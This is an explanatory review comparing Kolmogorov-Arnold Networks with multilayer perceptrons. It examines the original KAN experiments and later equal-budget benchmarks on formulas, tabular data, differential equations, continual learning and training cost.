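Liu and colleagues trained each KAN at nine successive grid sizes, from 3 to 1,000, with 200 steps of L-BFGS at each. They trained MLPs of various widths and depths for the same total of 1,800 steps each, then plotted test error against the number of parameters, $N$. The KANs' error fell almost as fast as the paper's theory allows, roughly as $N^{-4}$, while the MLPs improved slowly and soon levelled off. The gap was widest for the function of 100 variables.

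The experiment confirms that training can come close to the theoretical rate when the network has the right shape. It is weaker evidence about KANs and MLPs in general, because Liu and colleagues gave the KANs a shape that matched the target function. The [100, 1, 1] KAN can only add up 100 curves and apply one more to the total, as the target does, whereas an MLP has to learn that structure from the data. For the Bessel function, the [1, 1] KAN is a single spline, so the test compares a spline with a neural network at fitting a curve in one variable, a task splines are designed for. Liu and colleagues also trained the MLPs without refinements such as switching between optimisers or fitting a second network to the errors of the first, and deferred a comparison under better conditions. In the conference version, they add that the theorem's assumption is strong and that nobody should expect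 the scaling law to hold for all applications.

In that version, Liu and colleagues also trained a [4, 9, 1] KAN, the shape in Kolmogorov's theorem, on the function in the last row of the table, using 3,000 examples. It has 45 edges, while the [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN has 11. Some of its curves oscillated rapidly, and it began to overfit as the grid became finer. The smaller network learned smooth curves, and its test error stayed close to its training error. On this function, accuracy and readability go together, but both depend on a shape that the researchers took from the formula.

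### Fifteen special functions

Usually nobody knows the right network shape in advance. To test this situation, Liu and colleagues took 15 special functions of two variables from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Special functions, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals, turn up often in physics but can't be written in terms of elementary functions. They trained KANs of width 5 with two to six layers, with and without pruning, and refined the grids from 3 intervals to 200. The MLPs had a width of 5 or 100 and the same range of depths.

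The best KAN had a lower test error than the best MLP on all 15 functions. The gap was largest for the associated Legendre function with $m=0$, where the KAN had an RMSE of $5.25\times10^{-5}$ and the MLP $1.74\times10^{-2}$, about 330 times as large. The median gap was about 5.5-fold. The MLP's error for $m=0$ was more than ten times its error for $m=1$ or $m=2$, which suggests that the MLP fit unusually poorly there.

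For each function, Liu and colleagues report two KANs, the smallest pruned network with a test RMSE below 0.01 and the most accurate network they found. Here are five of the 15 functions.

| Function | Smallest KAN: shape and RMSE | Most accurate KAN: shape and RMSE | MLP: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Legendre, $m=0$ | [2, 2, 1], $5.25\times10^{-5}$ | the same network | $1.74\times10^{-2}$ |
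| Modified Bessel, first kind | [2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1], $9.28\times10^{-3}$ | the same network | $1.07\times10^{-2}$ |
| Modified Bessel, second kind | [2, 1, 1], $4.89\times10^{-3}$ | [2, 2, 1], $2.52\times10^{-5}$ | $1.67\times10^{-4}$ |
| Bessel, second kind | [2, 3, 1], $1.89\times10^{-3}$ | [2, 2, 2, 1], $1.49\times10^{-5}$ | $3.45\times10^{-4}$ |
| Jacobian elliptic | [2, 2, 1], $7.29\times10^{-3}$ | [2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], $1.33\times10^{-4}$ | $6.48\times10^{-4}$ |

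The smallest KAN beats the MLP on only 8 of the 15 functions. On six of those eight, the smallest and the most accurate KAN have the same shape. On the other nine of the 15, the shapes differ, and the smallest KAN beats the MLP on only two. For the Jacobian elliptic function, the smallest KAN has 6 curves and 11 times the MLP's error, while the KAN that beats the MLP has 16 curves across five layers. The smallest KAN only has to reach an error of 0.01, which is a loose threshold, so a reader could often find a KAN between the two in size and accuracy. Still, on nine functions, the KAN that beats the MLP is a different network from the one in the compact diagram used to show interpretability.

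Liu and colleagues say it would be mathematically surprising if special functions of several variables could be written in KAN form. This is reasonable for Bessel functions whose order is one of the inputs, but less so for the five spherical harmonics in the set. A spherical harmonic is a function of latitude times a function of longitude, and a [2, 2, 1] KAN can represent any product of two one-variable functions exactly. The two harmonics with $m=0$ do not depend on longitude, so they are functions of one variable, and the KANs had their lowest errors on them, around $2\times10^{-7}$.

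### Twenty-seven physics formulas

The Feynman dataset is a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. Liu and colleagues used 27 of its formulas with at least two variables, rewritten without units. One is the relativistic rule for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. They compared MLPs with three kinds of KAN: one whose shape they worked out by hand from the formula, a plain KAN of width 5, and a KAN pruned to a smaller shape. The MLPs also had width 5, with two to six layers and a choice of three fixed nonlinear functions.

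Liu and colleagues concluded that KANs and MLPs "behave comparably on average". Each of the 27 rows in their table gives the lowest test error for each of the four kinds of network, and the MLP's is the smallest in 9 rows. Comparing the MLP with one kind of KAN at a time is clearer.

| Kind of KAN | Formulas on which it beat the MLP |
|---|---|
| Shape worked out by hand | 8 of 27 |
| Plain, width 5 | 13 of 27 |
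| Pruned | 15 of 27 |
| Best of the three | 18 of 27 |

The fairest comparison is between the plain KAN and the MLP, which had the same width and the same range of depths, and they split the formulas almost evenly. The KANs' advantage in the last row comes from giving them three chances to win. Liu and colleagues also chose each network by its lowest test error over random seeds and depths, which makes all the errors look smaller than a user could expect, since a user has to choose a network before seeing how it does on new data. The effect may be stronger for KANs, because each run passes through seven grid sizes and the best one depends on where overfitting starts. The MLPs also had some extra chances, from the three nonlinear functions.

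Networks of equal width could also differ greatly in size. An MLP of width 5 with at most six layers has fewer than 200 parameters on any of these formulas. A plain KAN with two inputs, six layers and 200 intervals has 115 edges and more than 23,000 coefficients. Liu and colleagues plotted error against parameters for every formula, but the errors in their table are not adjusted for size. Because the MLPs could be so much smaller, a draw is a better result for them than it sounds. Wider MLPs might have done better still, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

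Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the Feynman formulas are too easy, since their outputs mostly vary smoothly or in one direction, whereas special functions often oscillate. This fits the results on special functions, where the KANs did better even though the MLPs could have a width of 100. It also narrows the claim, because much of the data outside mathematics varies smoothly too.

The KANs with shapes worked out by hand did worst, although each shape could in principle represent its formula. Their test errors were above 0.1 on three formulas, including $\arcsin(n\sin\theta)$, where the hand-shaped KAN had an RMSE of 0.122, against $7.9\times10^{-4}$ for the pruned KAN and $1.24\times10^{-3}$ for the MLP. All three shapes had at least four layers, which may have made them hard to train. Training evidently failed to find the good splines that, by Theorem 2.1, exist where the curves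 are smooth.

Pruning, by contrast, cost little accuracy. The pruned KAN had a lower error than the plain KAN on 14 of the 27 formulas, and the pruned shapes were usually smaller than the ones worked out by hand. For the velocity formula, the hand-built network needed five layers because it performed each multiplication and division separately, and the pruned one needed two. Liu and colleagues explain this with a trick from relativity. If one replaces each velocity by its "rapidity", the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the velocity, then velocities combine by simple addition:

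$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh\big(\text{artanh}\,u + \text{artanh}\,v\big)$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that a physicist who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from such a network. But the formula with rapidities needs only one middle node, and the pruned KAN has two, so its curves are not necessarily the rapidities. The pruned KAN also had an error of $1.19\times10^{-3}$, about twice the MLP's. They concede that these compact networks can be harder to interpret because they pack information into less space than people are used to.

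### A partial differential equation

The fourth experiment has the most impressive numbers. Liu and colleagues used a KAN to solve a Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a distribution of charge. They looked for a function $u$ on the square from −1 to 1 in each direction that satisfies

$$u_{xx} + u_{yy} = f$$

and equals zero on the boundary. They chose $f$ so that the solution was $u=\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y^2)$. The network never saw this solution during training. It received the coordinates of a point and produced a guess for $u$, and the training loss measured how far the guesses violated the equation at 10,000 points inside the square and departed from zero at 800 points on its edge. This approach is called a physics-informed neural network, and it normally uses an MLP.

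A two-layer KAN of width 10 reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-7}$ with about $10^2$ parameters. A four-layer MLP of width 100 reached about $10^{-5}$ with about $10^4$ parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the KAN as 100 times more accurate and 100 times more parameter-efficient. Their accuracy figure compares squared errors. In RMSE, which the other experiments use, the gap is tenfold, about $3\times10^{-4}$ against $3\times10^{-3}$, which is still large for a network with a hundredth of the parameters.

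Liu and colleagues also point out that the comparison may be unfair to MLPs, because the solution is a short formula, which KANs represent well. It is a product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, so a [2, 2, 1] KAN could represent it exactly. They think each architecture suits its own class of solutions and that identifying those classes would take detailed study. One equation is not enough for that, and solutions with shocks or irregular boundaries might give a different result.

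Liu and colleagues again mention that KANs train about ten times more slowly than multilayer perceptrons, so comparing the two by parameter count favors KANs. In the conference version, they estimate that the number of operations grows in proportion to the grid size, so a KAN with 200 intervals per curve needs about 40 times as much arithmetic as one with 5. Other researchers later repeated such comparisons with matched budgets.

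### Five peaks, one at a time

The last experiment concerns catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. Liu and colleagues placed five bell-shaped peaks along a line and trained a KAN and an MLP on the data around one peak at a time. The MLP lost the earlier peaks as it fitted each new one, while the KAN kept them all. The researchers attribute this to the local effect of each B-spline coefficient, so new data do not change distant parts of the curve.

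The experiment used a special set-up, whose code they published as a tutorial called *Example 8*. The KAN had shape [1, 1], so it was a single spline, with 200 intervals from −1 to 1. Each bump was at most 0.04 wide, while the data for one peak covered a stretch of 0.4, so the peaks shared hardly any coefficients. The code also removes the SiLU term and freezes the scale factors $w_b$ and $w_s$, which are trainable by default. In a comment, they call the freezing "important". If $w_s$ can change, fitting the second peak rescales the whole curve, including the first peak.

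Other researchers confirmed that these choices matter. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) repeated the test with the same shape and grid, and found that the KAN kept the earlier peaks when the scale factors were fixed but not when they were trainable. *SineKAN* (2024), which uses sine waves on the edges of a KAN, reports some forgetting on a similar task. Local splines protect the old peaks, and edge functions without local bumps lose this protection. A sine wave extends over the whole line, so changing it to fit one peak changes the curve everywhere.

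Even splines offer less protection in a deeper KAN. Curves past the first layer take hidden sums as inputs, and examples from different tasks can produce similar sums and so use the same stretch of a curve. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on forgetting that grows in proportion to this overlap. They then trained KANs on a series of addition tasks, first adding one to various numbers, then two, and so on up to five.

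With binary numbers, the KAN forgot almost nothing, but it added them bit by bit, and each step had only eight possible inputs. Its error on the later tasks fell while it was still learning the first, so those tasks required little new learning that could overwrite the old. With decimal numbers, each new task damaged performance on the earlier ones, though finer grids reduced the damage. Rahman and colleagues found that KANs also remained vulnerable to forgetting on images and language. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP* reports the same failure on more complex datasets whose tasks share features.

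## Benchmarks at equal parameters and equal compute

Liu and colleagues' experiments leave unclear how much of the KANs' lead came from unequal budgets. Other researchers soon compared KANs and MLPs with the same number of parameters or FLOPs, and some of these comparisons reversed the original result.

### What one connection costs

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, worked out both budgets for the original KAN design. For a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs, $d_{out}$ outputs, grid size $G$ and splines of order $K$, they count

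$$\text{parameters} = d_{in}\,d_{out}\,(G+K+3) + d_{out}$$

$$\text{FLOPs} = d_{in}\,d_{out}\,\big[9K(G+1.5K)+2G-2.5K+3\big] + d_{in}\,s$$

where $s$ is the cost of computing the SiLU once. An MLP layer of the same shape has $d_{in}d_{out}+d_{out}$ parameters and needs $2\,d_{in}d_{out}$ FLOPs, plus the cost of its nonlinear functions.

In the first formula, the three parameters beyond the $G+K$ spline coefficients include the scale factors $w_b$ and $w_s$. In the second, the term $9K(G+1.5K)$, for the recursive computation of the bumps, accounts for nearly all the compute. The table leaves out the small terms for biases and the SiLU.

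| Connection | Parameters | FLOPs | FLOPs per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| KAN, $G=3$, $K=2$ | 8 | 112 | 14 |
| KAN, $G=5$, $K=3$ | 11 | 262 | 24 |
| KAN, $G=20$, $K=3$ | 26 | 697 | 27 |
| KAN, $G=5$, $K=5$ | 13 | 563 | 43 |

At the usual settings of $G=5$ and $K=3$, a KAN with as many parameters as an MLP does about 12 times as much arithmetic. An MLP of width 100 has roughly as many parameters as a KAN of width 30 and roughly as many FLOPs as a KAN of width 9.

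The factor of 12 depends on the software. The original program computes the bumps separately for every connection. If all connections leaving a node share one grid, a program can compute the bumps once and reuse them. Each connection then needs eight multiplications and eight additions for the weighted sum, plus a few operations for the scale factors and the SiLU term. In a wide layer, this takes about 20 operations for 11 parameters, close to the MLP's ratio of two. Faster KAN programs work roughly this way, so a comparison at equal FLOPs using the formula above is fair to the software Liu and colleagues released but unfair to KANs in general.

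### Images, sound and text

Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs on 28 tasks. On most of them, both kinds of network had one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), with 32 to 1,024 nodes per layer in the MLPs and 2 to 16 in the KANs. For each task they plotted the best result each kind of network reached at each budget.

| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 tabular datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
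| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all 8, at equal parameters and at equal FLOPs |
| 2 sound datasets | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on sorting news by topic; on judging whether sentences are acceptable English, KAN slightly ahead at equal parameters and MLP at equal FLOPs |
| 8 formulas | KAN ahead on 7 at equal parameters; at equal FLOPs, KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, about equal on the rest |

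The image result is the clearest, and it has a plausible explanation. Classifying images mainly requires combining many pixels. A KAN uses eleven parameters to shape its response to the brightness of one pixel, while an MLP can use the same number for eleven connections. The exact shape of the response probably matters little when most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, as in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

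None of the KANs in the image tests would have been readable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even a KAN with two nodes in its first hidden layer has 1,568 curves leading into them.

Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score each network reached at any point in training, then used those scores to pick the best network at each budget. A user can't choose a network this way, because it requires knowing the answers in advance. The practice inflates every score, especially for whichever type of network gets more attempts. On the tabular data, the KANs had 144 combinations of width, grid, order and input range for each depth, while the MLPs had 12 combinations of width and nonlinear function. On the images, the KANs had 48 and the MLPs had 12. The bias should therefore have helped the KANs, so it can't explain why the MLPs won there. It may have contributed a little to the KANs' lead on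 formulas, where they had 12 combinations to the MLPs' 6.

Other choices put the KANs at a disadvantage. Training lasted only 20 passes through the data for nearly all the tasks other than the formulas. On the tabular, sound and text tasks, the MLPs had normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within a steady range. The KANs had none, though the extra input ranges were meant to compensate. Yu and colleagues also left out grid refinement, the step during training that produced the steep error curves in the KAN paper. They did check whether the optimiser mattered by repeating four tasks with L-BFGS, which Liu and colleagues had used. The MLPs still led on both image datasets and one tabular dataset, and the KANs kept their lead on the other tabular dataset.

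The 2026 comparisons below use tabular or physical data, so they do not test the 2024 results on images, sound and text, which came from small networks.

### Tabular data

Tabular data are a better test of the claim that these networks are both more accurate and more interpretable, because the columns have meanings and a curve for each one might be worth reading. The results also conflict more on tabular data.

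Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data*, compared KANs with MLPs on nine public datasets of 569 to about a million rows. Each network had one hidden layer, with 1 to 10 nodes in the KANs and 10 to 100 in the MLPs, which made the parameter counts comparable. They ran every configuration five times and reported the one with the highest average accuracy. KANs were more accurate on eight of the nine datasets.

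Most of the margins were small. The KAN scored 92.80% and the MLP 92.75% on classifying dry beans, and 86.80% and 86.73% on predicting diabetes. Both gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The KAN led by a point on data from a gamma-ray telescope and by two points on classifying molecules as musks. It lost by more than two points on the smallest dataset, on breast cancer.

The exception is a dataset of poker hands, where the task is to name the hand from the suit and rank of five cards. Poeta and colleagues made all the networks for this task ten times wider because the MLP was doing badly, but the KAN still reached 99.9% accuracy and the MLP 92.4% with equal numbers of parameters. They trained every network for only ten passes through the data, at one learning rate, and did not try a second hidden layer, so a better-tuned MLP might have closed some of the gap.

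MLPs won on six of eight datasets in the study by Yu and colleagues, while KANs won on eight of nine in the study by Poeta and colleagues. The two groups used different selections of datasets, and Yu and colleagues gave their MLPs more options: up to 1,024 nodes, a second hidden layer, normalisation and a choice of nonlinear functions. When the typical gap is a few tenths of a point, choices like these can decide the winner. The studies seem to agree on income data, where both found the KAN ahead. Poeta and colleagues left out decision-tree methods, which they acknowledge usually do better than neural networks on tables. A user who wants the most accurate model of a table would probably start with one of those.

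A larger study two years later, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026), found KANs more accurate than MLPs on nine of 12 tabular datasets. The average advantage was 1.8 percentage points and was statistically significant overall. The paper describes the configurations as having "equivalent parameter complexity", but on the nine datasets where both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes, the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On the other three, the KANs were half as wide as the MLPs and still had four to five times as many.

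Toledo and colleagues also trained the MLPs, but not the KANs, with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the nodes at each step to prevent overfitting. Losing about three nodes from a layer of 16 at every step makes learning harder. On a dataset that rates cars, the MLP's accuracy was 70.1% and its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 0.579. If 70.1% of the cars had the most common rating, a program that always named that rating would have the same accuracy and an F1 score of 0.578. So the MLP had probably learned almost nothing about cars, and the KAN, with an accuracy of 71.8%, had not learned much more.

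The study therefore provides little evidence about which architecture performs better with the same parameters or compute. With default settings, the KAN was slightly better but used far more compute. On tabular data, the earlier matched results remain the better evidence, and they show the two architectures performing similarly.

### Formulas and differential equations

Even in Yu and colleagues' tests, KANs beat MLPs on seven of eight formulas at equal parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to the splines, based on experiments that swapped one component at a time. At equal FLOPs, most of the lead disappeared. The eight formulas came from Liu and colleagues' own paper, so this is the most direct check on the original accuracy claim. The results support the claim when size is measured in parameters, as Liu and colleagues meant it, but not when it is measured in FLOPs.

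Differential equations are the other area where Liu and colleagues reported a large advantage for KANs. Shukla, Toscano and colleagues (2024) studied them in much more detail in *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations*. "FAIR" refers to principles for making research reusable, not to equal budgets, though the budgets were equal in several tests. One of their test problems was the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency. They trained the networks in the same way as Liu and colleagues did in their Poisson experiment.

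Besides MLPs and KANs with B-splines, they tested KANs whose edge functions are Chebyshev polynomials, which a computer can evaluate quickly. They also tried both architectures with residual-based attention, a training method that gives more weight to points where the error is largest. The table gives results for networks of about 300 parameters, with error as a percentage of the size of the true solution.

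| Network | Parameters | Error | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 304 | 1.03% | 64 ms |
| KAN, B-splines | 300 | 0.735% | 4,550 ms |
| KAN, B-splines, grid refined during training | 240–690 | 0.476% | 3,243 ms |
| KAN, Chebyshev | 350 | 0.530% | 183 ms |
| MLP with attention | 304 | 0.354% | 108 ms |
| KAN, Chebyshev, with attention | 350 | 0.376% | 243 ms |

Every KAN beat the MLP with ordinary training. Switching to residual-based attention cut the MLP's error by two thirds, more than any change of architecture did, and made it the most accurate network in the table by a small margin. The KAN with B-splines took 71 times as long per step as the plain MLP, so it would not have been competitive at equal training time.

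Shukla and colleagues therefore used only Chebyshev KANs when they matched computing time. They compared an MLP of 30,300 parameters with a KAN of 15,840, and the two took roughly the same time per training step. With attention, the KAN's error was 0.160% and the MLP's was 0.206%. For a more rapidly oscillating solution, they compared an MLP of 82,304 parameters with a KAN of 20,960. The KAN had an error of 0.381%, against 1.72% for the MLP, and took less time per step.

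The same KAN without attention failed on the harder problem because its training error became undefined early on. Chebyshev KANs with more than five hidden layers, or with polynomials of degree higher than six, also failed. Shukla and colleagues traced the failures to rounding errors. Storing numbers at twice the usual precision prevented the failures but required more computation.

A test on fluid in a square box with a moving lid gave similar results. At a moderate flow speed, a Chebyshev KAN with 7,104 parameters was slightly more accurate than an MLP with 44,283 but took two and a half times as long per step. At a higher speed, the MLP's errors were about 20% and the KAN's were over 100%. When Shukla and colleagues added artificial viscosity to stabilise training, both improved greatly and neither was clearly ahead.

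Shukla and colleagues conclude that the original B-spline KANs lack accuracy and efficiency, and that the modified ones perform about as well as MLPs but are less robust. The criticism of efficiency is well founded, but their Helmholtz results don't fully support the criticism of accuracy, because the B-spline KANs beat the plain MLP there.

The strongest recent result in favour of KANs is on the same kind of problem. Dzimah, Rubio Herranz and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared the two kinds of network on nine differential equations, using the original KAN software. They matched parameter counts, at roughly 100 to 200 for equations in one variable and 650 to 700 for equations in two, and trained every configuration ten times from different random starts. KANs had the lower error on all nine equations. Here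 are the results for five of them, with the best network of each kind.

| Equation | Best MLP, error | Best KAN, error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth | 0.077% | 0.0019% | 40 |
| Airy's equation | 0.70% | 0.023% | 30 |
| Laplace | 0.50% | 0.058% | 9 |
| Poisson | 0.195% | 0.082% | 2.4 |
| Heat | 0.85% | 0.45% | 1.9 |

Across all nine equations, the median ratio is about 6. The KANs' results also varied much less between random starts, which contradicts the complaint about robustness, at least for small networks with B-splines.

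Dzimah and colleagues matched the networks only on parameter count. They say they focus on accuracy because it often matters more than speed in this field. For the logistic equation, the best KAN had shape [1, 7, 1] and 112 parameters, and the best MLP had one hidden layer of 40 nodes and 121 parameters. By Yu and colleagues' formula, the KAN did about 18 times as much arithmetic. With as much arithmetic as the KAN, the MLP could have had two hidden layers of 37 nodes each.

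At this size the MLPs were also hard to train. On the logistic equation, an MLP with four hidden layers of five nodes had an average error of 90%, with a standard deviation of 30%, as would happen if nine of the ten runs ended with an error of 100% and one succeeded. The function that is zero everywhere satisfies the logistic equation and violates only the starting condition, so most of these MLPs probably settled on it. Dzimah and colleagues also left out refinements such as residual-based attention to keep the comparison simple. That is reasonable, but residual-based attention had put the MLP ahead at 300 parameters on the Helmholtz equation.

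The 2026 study confirms that KANs are more accurate at a few hundred parameters on smooth, low-dimensional problems when both networks use plain training. It doesn't test whether they are still more accurate at equal computing time. The best family of edge functions may also depend on the equation, as it did in a comparison by Farea and Celebi that Noorizadegan and colleagues cite.

The accurate KANs in this study weren't particularly readable. The solution of the Laplace problem is another product that a [2, 2, 1] KAN can represent exactly, with six curves, but the most accurate KAN had shape [2, 23, 1] and 69 curves. The best KAN for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, had 70 curves. Dzimah and colleagues did not say what any of these curves meant.

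### Pressure on a wing

A test on engineering data shows how much the result depends on network size. Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, wanted a fast substitute for the simulations that engineers use to compute the air pressure on a wing. They had 98 simulations of one wing section at different speeds and angles, and used 39 for training, 20 for validation (choosing settings) and 39 for testing. Each network had to predict the pressure at a point on the surface from the speed, the angle and the point's position.

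| | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 725,249 | 6,875 |
| RMSE on the test set | 0.0311 | 0.0346 |
| Average absolute error on the test set | 0.0085 | 0.0137 |
| Correlation measure $R^2$ | 0.9960 | 0.9951 |

The KAN used Chebyshev polynomials and had two hidden layers of 25 nodes. Its average absolute error was 60% higher than the MLP's. Jaraiz and colleagues call the KAN marginally inferior, which is true of its RMSE but not of its average error. A few large errors near shock waves dominate the RMSE for both networks. A third kind of network, which could use information about neighbouring points on the wing, did best.

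The KAN had about a hundredth as many parameters as the MLP, so the comparison also included smaller MLPs, some with even fewer parameters than the KAN. These smaller MLPs usually had slightly larger errors than the KAN. The best of them kept eleven hidden layers and were very narrow, while the best KAN was shallow.

*MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) also found that KANs outperformed MLPs in shallow networks. Its tasks were learning the solutions of differential equations and the motion of particles, so the pattern extends beyond wings.

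The comparison among small models is flawed because Jaraiz and colleagues made it on the validation set, which they had also used to pick the best KAN out of hundreds of configurations. A network chosen for its low error on one set of data tends to do better on that set than on new data, and this one did. Its mean squared error was about 0.0008 on the validation set, slightly lower than the large MLP's, but 0.0012 on the test set, higher than the large MLP's 0.00097. The KAN's lead over the small MLPs might also shrink on the test set.

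Finding a good KAN also took a lot of searching, since only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen configurations trained successfully. Most of the others failed because the parameter updates grew out of control. Even with good settings, some random seeds gave a KAN with very large errors, while the MLP's results barely changed from seed to seed. The KAN needed about 50 passes through the data where the MLP needed about 500, but the saving on one run has to make up for the compute spent on the search. These results confirm, on a practical problem, the instability that Shukla and colleagues had reported two years earlier for Chebyshev KANs.

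### Learning digits in stages

The original claim about forgetting rested on a test with five peaks along a line. Yu and colleagues tried a more standard test, class-incremental learning, in which a network is trained on new categories in stages and must still recognise the old ones. They split the MNIST digits into three tasks (0 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 9), trained each network on the tasks in turn with one pass through the data for each, and then tested it on all three. These are the results for networks with about 400,000 parameters.

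| Accuracy after the last task | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–2 | 0% | 74.5% |
| Digits 3–5 | 0% | 64.6% |
| Digits 6–9 | 95.1% | 87.7% |
| Average of the three | 31.7% | 75.6% |

The KAN forgot the first two tasks completely at every size tested, and also when its FLOPs matched the MLP's. With 100,000 parameters, it learned the last task less well than the MLP (61% against 73%) and still scored zero on the other two, which suggests that the forgetting wasn't simply a result of learning the last task faster.

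Images of a 7 and images of a 2 use the same range of pixel brightness, so different tasks change the same parts of the curves, and the local bumps do little to prevent forgetting. The last task also contains no digit below 6, so a network trained on it learns never to predict 0 through 5.

*A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports a different result on the same kind of test. At equal parameters, a KAN built with EfficientKAN, a faster implementation, outperformed both the MLP and the original KAN. Freezing the scale factors, which had preserved one-dimensional peaks, did not help with images. The results conflict partly because Yu and colleagues tested the original KAN design. Rahman and colleagues later found that KANs still forget on images. Together, these findings give no reason to expect a KAN to remember better simply because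 it is a KAN.

### Training and inference time

People who use these networks pay for computing time, which is not exactly proportional to parameter count or FLOPs. Each ratio below is the KAN's training time divided by the MLP's.

| Comparison | Sizes | KAN's time relative to the MLP's |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues, fitting a jagged curve, B-splines | 4,317 and 3,401 parameters | 140 times per step |
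| Shukla and colleagues, Helmholtz equation, B-splines | About 300 parameters each | 71 times per step |
| Shukla and colleagues, Helmholtz equation, Chebyshev | 350 and 304 parameters | 2.9 times per step |
| Poeta and colleagues, tabular data, faster spline program | Comparable parameters | 1.5 to 2.5 times |
| Toledo and colleagues, tabular data, B-splines | KAN 4 to 17 times larger | 52 to about 2,300 times |

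In the curve-fitting test, the KAN reached an error of 0.32% in 25,000 steps, compared with 0.81% for the MLP in 100,000 steps. But the KAN's training would have taken about 76 minutes, and the MLP's about two. A scientist fitting one curve may accept an hour of training for a smaller error. The training time matters much more when the job involves training hundreds of networks to find good settings, as the wing study did.

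The largest ratios come from Toledo and colleagues, whose KAN took nearly two hours to train on a dataset of emails, while their MLP took three seconds. On the datasets where both networks had the same shape, Yu and colleagues' formula predicts about 131 times as much arithmetic for the KAN, and the measured ratios ran from 52 to 321. The KAN was also slower at making predictions, taking 1.1 seconds on a dataset of mushrooms, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for the MLP. The slowdown that Liu and colleagues estimated at about tenfold in 2024 was still a problem in 2026 for users of B-spline KANs with default settings.

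The table shows how much the faster versions of KANs help. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that most researchers who use KANs for differential equations have switched to Chebyshev polynomials because B-splines take so much computation. A reader can still plot a Chebyshev edge function, but it lacks the local control of a spline.

EfficientKAN keeps the splines and saves time and memory by not storing the values entering and leaving every edge function. The original program stores these values to draw the network, prune it and match its curves to named formulas. Without them, EfficientKAN has no built-in way to prune a trained network or turn its curves into formulas.

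## Experiments that swap one component at a time

A benchmark compares whole designs, so when a KAN beats an MLP on a formula, the cause could be the learned curves, the separate curve on every edge, the order of operations or the SiLU term. In an ablation study, researchers change one of these, retrain the network and see whether the difference in accuracy disappears. If adding one KAN component to an MLP lets it match the KAN, that component probably explains the KAN's lead.

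### A KAN layer as a basis expansion

Such swaps are possible because a KAN layer separates into two steps. Call the SiLU $B_0$ and the spline bumps $B_1$ to $B_{G+k}$, and absorb the redundant scale factors into the coefficients. The layer then reads

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i) = \sum_i \sum_{m=0}^{G+k} c_{j,i,m}\,B_m(x_i)$$

If all the edges leaving a node share one grid, the values $B_m(x_i)$ do not depend on the output $j$. One can stack them in a long vector $\mathbf{b}(\mathbf{x})$ and put the coefficients in a matrix $C$:

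$$\mathbf{y} = C\,\mathbf{b}(\mathbf{x})$$

With two inputs, $G=5$ and $k=3$, the expanded vector has 18 entries, nine for each input. A layer with three outputs multiplies this vector by a 3-by-18 matrix of coefficients. The expansion has no trainable parameters while the grid stays fixed, and the matrix multiplication is the same linear map that an MLP uses.

If an MLP layer applies its nonlinearity before its linear map, it computes $\mathbf{y} = W\sigma(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}$, so it passes each input through one fixed function where this KAN layer uses nine. A deep MLP alternates linear and nonlinear steps, and one can draw the boundary between layers on either side of the nonlinearity, so the order of the steps matters only at the ends of the network. An MLP mixes the raw inputs before applying a nonlinearity, while a KAN applies nonlinear functions to each raw input before mixing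 them. Yu and colleagues give a similar derivation and conclude that a KAN is a special type of MLP.

The faster program EfficientKAN computes the layer this way, and according to *KANLib* (2026), the original software adopted EfficientKAN's shared calculation of the bumps in June 2024. Noorizadegan and colleagues point out that the simplest KAN, a single layer with one input, is mathematically the same as kernel regression, a classical way of fitting data with fixed basis functions. The two differ only in how they find the coefficients.

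### Replacing the splines with Gaussians

If the layer is an expansion followed by a linear map, it should be possible to change only the expansion. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, Li (2024) replaced the cubic B-splines with Gaussians, $\exp(-(x-c)^2/2h^2)$, each with a fixed centre $c$ and width $h$. Li showed that a cubic B-spline and a Gaussian nearly coincide after rescaling. This version, FastKAN, also normalises each layer's inputs, so it does not need to move its grid.

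Li timed a FastKAN layer against an EfficientKAN layer, each with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and eight bumps per input. FastKAN computed the output in 223 microseconds and EfficientKAN in 742. Training also requires a backward pass to compute the adjustments to the parameters, and over both passes together FastKAN was only 1.25 times as fast. With a [784, 64, 10] network, the two programs learned the MNIST digits about equally well.

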